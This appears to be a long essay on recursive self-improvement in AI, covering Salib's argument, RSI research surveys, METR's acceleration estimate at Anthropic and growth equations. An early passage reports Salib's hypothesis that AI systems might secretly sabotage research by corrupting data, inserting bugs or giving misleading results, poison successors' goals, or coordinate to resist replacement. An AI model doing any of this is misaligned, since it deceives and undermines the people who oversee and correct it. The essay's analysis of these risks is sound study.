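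Salib starts from the usual argument that superintelligence would endanger people. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making sure that a system has the goals its makers intend. Salib argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI would face the same problem.

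The AI could not always solve this problem by giving its successor the same goal. If each is trying to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal.

The AI might also have learned a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to open chests in a virtual world where there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved the program to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An AI that developers had rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting metal was more efficient and come to value that instead. The first AI could not easily prevent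 this by copying its real goal into the successor, because the goal would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Most people can understand why a more intelligent machine might be dangerous, but only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will understand the danger before they can build a successor, and will wait to build one until they can control it. GPT-4 could explain the danger in 2024, though it was not very good at AI research. But a system that can explain a risk won't necessarily try to avoid it, especially if its developers have trained it to carry out the tasks they set.

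The larger difficulty is that companies decide whether to build the next model. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves or by using AI systems with no awareness of their own goals. He doesn't count the second case as self-improvement, but it is recursive self-improvement in the broader sense that Ord and most recent writers use. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe could run on AI systems of this kind.

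An AI's reluctance to help build its successor would matter only if the AI could act on it. A company could retrain or replace a model that refused to help, or divide the project into small programming tasks that gave little sign of their purpose. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that train their successors, so any reluctance has not stopped the work.

An AI might resist secretly instead. Salib suggests that AI systems could slow human researchers down by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry, that a misaligned AI "poisons" the development of its successors, for instance by trying to pass on its own goals. An AI that expected the company to build a successor anyway would have a stronger reason to do this than to stand aside, because standing aside would let someone else set the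 successor's goals. So if Salib's premises are right, companies have a reason to check their AI systems' research carefully, which would slow the loop.

The argument applies more directly to a closed loop, where the AI would decide whether and when to train its successor. Such a system might delay until it had solved alignment. But its developers would probably notice a long delay and replace it with one more willing to continue, particularly if a competitor was moving ahead. Salib thinks AI systems might resist this pressure by cooperating, because they could show one another their code and there might be very few of them at first. Cooperation would be harder if several companies each ran a large AI workforce. The AI's caution could then keep progress gradual only if the companies accepted the delay or failed to recognise its cause.

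## Whether AI researchers now work on recursive self-improvement

Several leading companies are trying to build AI systems that do AI research, and academic work on self-improving systems has grown quickly. The claim that almost nobody works on recursive self-improvement (RSI) is therefore out of date. But people use the term for very different kinds of work, and little of the published research is about an AI system that develops its successor without human help.

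### From a data shortage to a named field

In April 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on how far models could train on data generated by themselves or other models. Setlur, Kang and colleagues explained the reason in *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, which is that large models need more good text than the internet can supply. Their description of the workshop does not mention recursion or an intelligence explosion.

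A year later, ICLR (2026) hosted a workshop with RSI in its name. The organisers wrote that RSI was "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems", and gave examples such as agents that rewrite their own code and robots that correct their controllers as data comes in. The workshop's list of *Accepted Papers* (2026) has 110 entries, on subjects including robot manipulation, database queries, recommender systems and agents that prepare academic presentations. Only a handful of titles, such as "Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research", concern AI research itself.

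The label "recursive self-improvement" has spread very recently. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with that phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 up to 17 October 2026, of which 153 had appeared in 2026, including 106 since 1 September. Some of this growth is probably relabelling, because researchers had published similar methods for years under names such as "self-refinement" and "self-training".

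### What the companies are trying to build

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would have a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Pachocki had already described automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

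OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The date for the second target has not changed, but OpenAI now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", a more modest goal than full autonomy. People still choose priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system.

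OpenAI calls progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission, but says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely and that rapid RSI may not be something to pursue. It has shown some willingness to slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra because the model might be skilled at hacking. Over the next week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Restricting one model can therefore leave the total amount of research almost unchanged.

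Anthropic has set no such date. In June 2026 it wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and it described RSI as a possible result. By September, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in Fortune. The Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory devoted to RSI, according to the overview *RSI Is the New AGI*.

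Some of the people doing this work think it is well advanced. According to IFP, an American think tank, a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The employees based this call partly on the claim that the companies are close to fully automating this research. Employees can see work that outsiders cannot, but a letter calling for action doesn't measure how advanced that work is.

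These aims and activities show that "nobody works on it" is false, but they are weaker evidence that RSI is near. A company has commercial reasons to attempt RSI even if success is uncertain, because an AI system that did only part of a researcher's job would still be valuable. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes the companies' efforts but calls RSI "distant", arguing that it probably still needs several breakthroughs.

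### What the published research consists of

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 arXiv papers from 2024 to July 2026 and sorted them by what the system improves and by how much human involvement remains in the process.

The largest group, with 393 papers, concerns systems that improve while in use. In Self-Refine, from 2023, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, and the gain disappears when the task ends. Other systems keep their changes, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. It tests each change on a set of coding problems, rather than looking for a proof as Schmidhuber's design did, and keeps an archive of the results.

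Another 340 papers concern training. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and is trained on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and then the process repeats. The improvement lasts because training changes the model itself. But because STaR checks only the answer, the model can also learn from bad reasoning that reached the correct answer by luck.

In 318 papers, researchers try to improve the evaluator, which determines whether one version is better than another. Most self-improving agents are scored on a fixed test, which may become a poor guide as they get better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses this by evolving the agents and their evaluators together.

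Only 139 papers, about 11 percent, concern AI systems that do research. The best-known example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which writes candidate programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Its discoveries include better scheduling for Google's data centres and faster code for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in AI. These help Google develop more AI. The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

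Even AI agents that do research don't necessarily make research more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that such agents can make a model cheaper to train without making the process that found the saving more efficient. Finding another saving then takes just as much work, or more if the easy ones have already been found.

The other axis is who checks the improvement. At one end, a person reviews every change, as when an engineer reads code from an AI assistant. In the middle, an automatic signal, such as a test, guides the loop, and people examine the outcome and decide whether to use it. At the other end, the loop is closed, meaning that no human reviews it.

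Chen, Wang and Qu place nearly all the papers in the middle. They give no count of closed-loop papers but describe that part of their grid as "sparse everywhere". The published example closest to AI developing AI by itself is A-Evolve-Training, which managed the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. In four rounds over several weeks, without human involvement, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

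Partway through, A-Evolve-Training detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on the external target stayed flat, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. Eurisko lacked this kind of judgement when one of its rules inflated its own rating. But people had chosen the objective and the range of changes that A-Evolve-Training could try, so the loop was closed only within those limits.

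Closed loops are rare partly because they tend to stall. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models increasingly reworded what they already had. After a single outside check in the third round, the revisions contained more new information again. This supports Heylighen's view that a mind needs contact with the world, but it also suggests that a little contact may be enough, though nobody has established how much.

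The survey shows what kinds of work exist more reliably than it shows how common each kind is. Chen, Wang and Qu found 379 of the papers by searching for particular topics, including evaluators, which enlarged some groups. They also covered only published work. Large experiments in automated AI research are expensive and mostly happen inside companies, which may keep the results private. Closed-loop research could therefore be more common than the survey suggests.

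### Whether the systems get better at improving

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a system getting better at making improvements, which doesn't necessarily happen when a system improves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how well researchers test for this ability. Of the 173 papers in their search, 114 reported experiments with a working improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

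A self-improvement loop can appear to work even when none of its changes help. Suppose a program scores its starting version and 99 changes on a test with some random error, and accepts a change whenever it beats the highest score so far. If the changes make no real difference, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third 1 in 3, and so on down to 1 in 100 for the last. These chances add up to about 4.2, so the program will accept around four useless changes on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, its score will also rise by about 2.5 times their standard deviation. Researchers can catch this mistake by testing on new problems that weren't used to choose the changes, as 60 percent of the 90 studies did. Only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

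Showing that the improver itself has got better is harder, because the system it works on changes at the same time. If any improver can raise one starting system by 0.1 points and another by 0.8, a new improver working on the second will look eight times better than an old one working on the first, even though the two improvers are equally good. A fair test gives both improvers the same starting system and the same budget. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran this test.

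These percentages are approximate because an AI assistant did most of the initial classification. A person independently classified 30 of the papers, and where the two disagreed, a third reader almost always sided with the person. The person's results show the same pattern, with even fewer studies meeting the standards. Most papers described as RSI have yet to demonstrate that the improvement is recursive, though a missing test does not mean that a claim is false.

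### What the "self" refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that it is unclear what the "self" in the term is. Salvaggio discusses a remark in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey that every improvement loop assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Such a signal exists for a particular task, like making code run faster. A system that improves at that task has not necessarily improved in the other ways needed to build its successor.

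The examples in the survey differ in what gets improved. STaR changes a model, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code around a model, and AlphaEvolve's discoveries improved Google's infrastructure. At OpenAI or Anthropic, it is arguably the whole company that improves, including its staff and computers.

Where the "self" begins matters less for the speed of progress than it may seem. A company can create a feedback loop without answering that question, as long as each round of work is more productive than the last. But if the self includes the company's staff, they can also slow the loop. Salvaggio's objection is strongest against people who take rapid progress in coding as proof that an AI could soon run the entire process alone.

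Salvaggio also cites an experiment on research judgement that used questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference. AI agents had to design and carry out their own studies of the same questions, and the researchers who had submitted the papers graded them. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. A-Evolve-Training did change course, but it had a fixed objective and an outside score to signal problems, both of which are often missing in open research questions.

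### What researchers said in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would worsen the other risks by bringing dangerous abilities sooner and leaving less time to respond. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve RSI. Yet 16 of the transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

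Of the 25 people, 20 were worried and 16 expressed doubts, so at least 11 must have done both. Someone can believe that AI research could become dangerously automated and still doubt that this would lead to an explosion. One company scientist criticised the "all or nothing view" that somebody would one day get RSI working, and expected it to arrive much more gradually.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

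Both groups had reasons for their views besides the evidence. Company staff said they regularly discussed these scenarios, with their leaders' encouragement. They had also seen earlier predictions of failure prove wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which have a financial interest in promising it. One student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This supports the suspicion that earlier researchers avoided RSI partly to protect their reputations.

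The sample cannot show how common any of these opinions were. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. They found seven participants by searching for people who had written on subjects such as RSI, and eight through conference workshops, including the 2025 one on self-improving models. The other ten came through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. People recruited in these ways were likely to find the subject important, whichever side they took. The interviewers also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which helped widen the range of views.

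The figure of 20 in 25 therefore cannot be compared with the older surveys of thousands of researchers. The division between companies and universities is also uncertain because it compares seven people with nine, one author developed the categories alone, and an AI system sorted some of the answers. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. They show that by 2025 some researchers at the leading companies treated automated AI research as a practical matter.

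### Why experts who see the same evidence disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability and those who expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important tasks. Participants nevertheless broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one.

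Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next until people are no longer involved.
- AI takes over more and more of the research, but the discoveries become too small to sustain the acceleration.
- Some tasks resist automation, so people remain involved and limit the overall pace.
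- Research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

All four can look alike at the start, and each group can explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, AI systems had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. A rise in the share of automated tasks could mean that the rest would follow, or that AI had finished the easy ones and progress was about to stall.

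Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, but they think some kinds would help. The fourth picture would gain support if people kept having to take on new work that AI cannot do. If a company stopped hiring junior engineers but kept hiring scientists, that would suggest it expected to automate engineering well before the choice of what to study. Toner and colleagues also recommend measuring whether AI training methods are improving faster than before, since a company can automate many tasks without speeding up its research much.

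## How much AI already speeds up AI research

One company, Anthropic, has let outsiders check whether its models are improving faster than they used to, which is the kind of measurement Toner and colleagues recommended. Staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

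Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. It is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's online summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the finding significant but thinks it unclear how well it applies to more complex work.

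### How METR measured progress

A single test is a poor measure of AI progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. Passing a test that most strong models fail raises a model's score more than passing one that almost every model passes. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes many internal tests.

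In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

The scale has no natural unit, so these assumptions matter a lot. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. The rate of progress appears to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But that depends on how much harder the tests separating the last two models are than those separating the first two. If the method overestimates this difference, the last model might belong at 121, and progress would have barely sped up. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, its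 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Better tests would narrow the range, but they are becoming harder to make. Anthropic's models already pass a growing share of the company's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' research skills are also improving quickly and getting harder to measure with METR's tests.

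The figure of 1.9 also compares Anthropic's models only with its own earlier ones. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that the redactions took out "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

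METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it is funded by donations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR pointed out that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed. The public therefore has a rough number and METR's assurance that undisclosed evidence supports it.

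Anthropic described the speed-up more cautiously in public than in private. According to Brinsa, its public risk report in August said the gain from AI was significant but less than a doubling. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

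The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

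### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It was less sure about other causes, and thought they had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

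The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants for that speedup, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which supports the part of this account about OpenAI.

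The lower figure of 1.4 also fits this explanation, since a company that was catching up would show a larger speedup relative to its own past than to the whole industry's. But Anthropic could have gained from both reasoning training and AI assistance, and METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not. METR's reasons for the 80 percent are redacted, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

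The shape of the change is also in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone could argue for that on public models alone, but the unreleased ones kept the scores climbing and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, reports that, on a redrawn version of METR's graph, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well.

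All these readings except the single jump imply that Anthropic's models are now improving faster, but not that the rate of improvement is still rising, which an intelligence explosion would require. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is nearer than he had thought, but he thinks it could "go either way" whether the speed-up would then sustain itself.

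### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Companies more often publish figures on how much of the work AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

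The first figure is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of the week writing code, and AI does 80 percent of that work. This frees 32 percent of the week, so the same work takes 68 percent as long, and the researcher can do about 1.5 times as much. If checking the AI's code uses up half the time saved, the gain falls to about 1.2 times. The gain also depends on the code being good enough to use. A March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark.

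Researchers want more code than they did before, whereas the example assumes they want the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much approved code per day into the company's shared code as they did in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done.

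Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as much research. In one standard economic model, if coding accounts for a third of the value of the work, total output rises by the cube root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code doubles it. Kwa's conclusion depends on each line of new code being as useful as a line of the old. But AI may write longer programs for the same job, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

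The 26 percent figure is closer to a measure of research because it covers whole pieces of work. But Anthropic claims that Claude "leads" this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and people still supervise it. If AI did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work without taking up anyone's time, people would have only the other 74 percent to do and could finish about 1.35 times as fast. The share rose from 1 percent in five months, which is more striking than its current level. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027, and AI may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the first 26 percent was.

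In September 2026, OpenAI instead reported a milestone, the arrival of its "research intern". This indicates that AI can finish some jobs lasting several days, but does not show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI uses agents to train, evaluate and secure future models, and that AI helps in practically every part of the company. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

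### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers must have become for overall progress to double, rather than estimating the effect on progress from how much AI helps each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) put the answer at about ten times but called it very uncertain.

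The calculation treats AI progress as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, and assumes that AI has sped up only the software. If software and training compute each used to contribute a factor of three a year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold, the equivalent of two such years in one. Training compute would still contribute only a factor of three, so software would have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of software progress at the old rate. Cotra estimated that software progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

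Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and that more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often use a formula of this kind, called Cobb-Douglas:

software progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. That gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

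The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies hired more people and bought more chips every year, which offset the increasing difficulty. Now that progress is faster, researchers are using up the easy ideas faster, but the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate. The help from AI must therefore keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra thought the required speed-up might be about tenfold after several months.

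Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything from reading to typing going ten times faster. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and duplicate work.

The result depends heavily on the first number. The table applies the same steps to each of METR's estimates, except for the final allowance for harder ideas. The calculations assume that AI caused all the acceleration and that software and training compute previously contributed equally.

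| Overall progress compared with before | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration would lower the third row from 7.8 to about 6. The formula's weighting of labour against experiment compute matters just as much. Tripling software progress would take about 5 times the labour if labour were twice as important as compute, and 27 times if it were half as important. Cotra's reasoning establishes that researchers must have sped up more than their company's progress did, as long as AI works by speeding up researchers, but the figure of ten is much less certain.

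Tasks that are hard to automate also limit how much individual researchers can speed up. If a fifth of the job stayed at its old speed, researchers could become at most five times faster, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with nearly everything they do. Researchers might get around this by trying many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, as the person who told METR about skipped experiments seems to have done. But that uses more compute, which is assumed to be limited in the calculation.

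### What staff report

Cotra noted that the result "lines up surprisingly well" with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October 2026 that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Those reports came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In May, METR replied that the survey provided little evidence either way because too few people had answered, the questions offered only coarse choices, and their framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that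 the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic staff had earlier said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked Anthropic to publish the exact question it had asked them and how long they had spent answering it. The wording matters because "four times as productive" could mean finishing the same tasks in a quarter of the time or producing four times as much value.

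METR separated these two meanings in a survey of technical workers published in May 2026. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is what the worker, the team or its leaders would find useful. An engineer who used to make one chart a day and now makes ten in the same time is ten times faster at making charts, but if only two are worth looking at, the value has just doubled. Speed can also understate the benefit, for instance when AI lets people take on more valuable work.

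People can also be wrong about how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, so the measured slowdown did not depend on the developers' judgement.

That experiment used much weaker tools, and METR has found it hard to repeat. In February 2026, METR reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in a later study were withholding some tasks from it because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound. Self-reports may exaggerate the speed-up while controlled experiments underestimate it, and the gap could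 widen as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

### Research without a clear target

Most of these measurements concern tasks with a known goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, which tests AI on research questions where nobody has specified the answer or the method.

Salvaggio's example of weak research judgement came from this experiment. AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. Authors know their question in detail and can tell whether a result would have helped them. Peer review would be a weaker test, because reviewers at AI conferences were unreliable judges of quality even before AI began writing papers and reviews.

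This last point makes the test relevant to recursive self-improvement, because many forecasts assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and keep whatever is useful. A shadow evaluation checks whether that works. In this experiment the agents' judgement was much weaker than their engineering.

The experiment included only two case studies, too few to establish how often agents fail in this way. The researchers also chose the papers, designed the software that ran the agents and interpreted their logs, and they accept that their biases could have affected the outcome. Authors might also undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But other teams can repeat the test with new papers and stronger models to see whether the weakness is disappearing.

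The result is compatible with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". An agent that is good at engineering but bad at judgement can still save a lot of time for a person who supplies the judgement. The result is harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up, which would require either that choosing questions and deciding when to give up take less than a tenth of a researcher's time, or that AI speed up those tasks too.

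In their August 2026 note "Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?", Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. This approach doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, and it covers problems that people cared about before AI could solve them.

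Counts of discoveries have problems too. A count can rise because more people are searching, or because AI makes it easy to find minor results that nobody had bothered to look for. A steady count could hide an acceleration if the remaining problems were getting harder. Public records are least complete for AI research, because companies keep their most valuable training methods secret. Progress inside a company could speed up well before it appeared in public records.

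## Whether diminishing returns and scarce compute would keep progress gradual

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress at one company, that could be a one-time speedup or the start of a continuing acceleration. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for such problems, and much of the quantitative dispute about an intelligence explosion is over which numbers to put into it.

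### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. When A doubles, half as much computing does the same job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. Let L be the amount of research effort. Then:

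growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 24 percent for the same number of researchers. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β.

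Under full automation, AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research labor L then grows in proportion to software efficiency A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of software progress.

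| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of A | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 15.7 months |
| Ten doublings in all (about a thousandfold) | 26 months | 91 months |
| Endless doublings | 35 months | No finite time |

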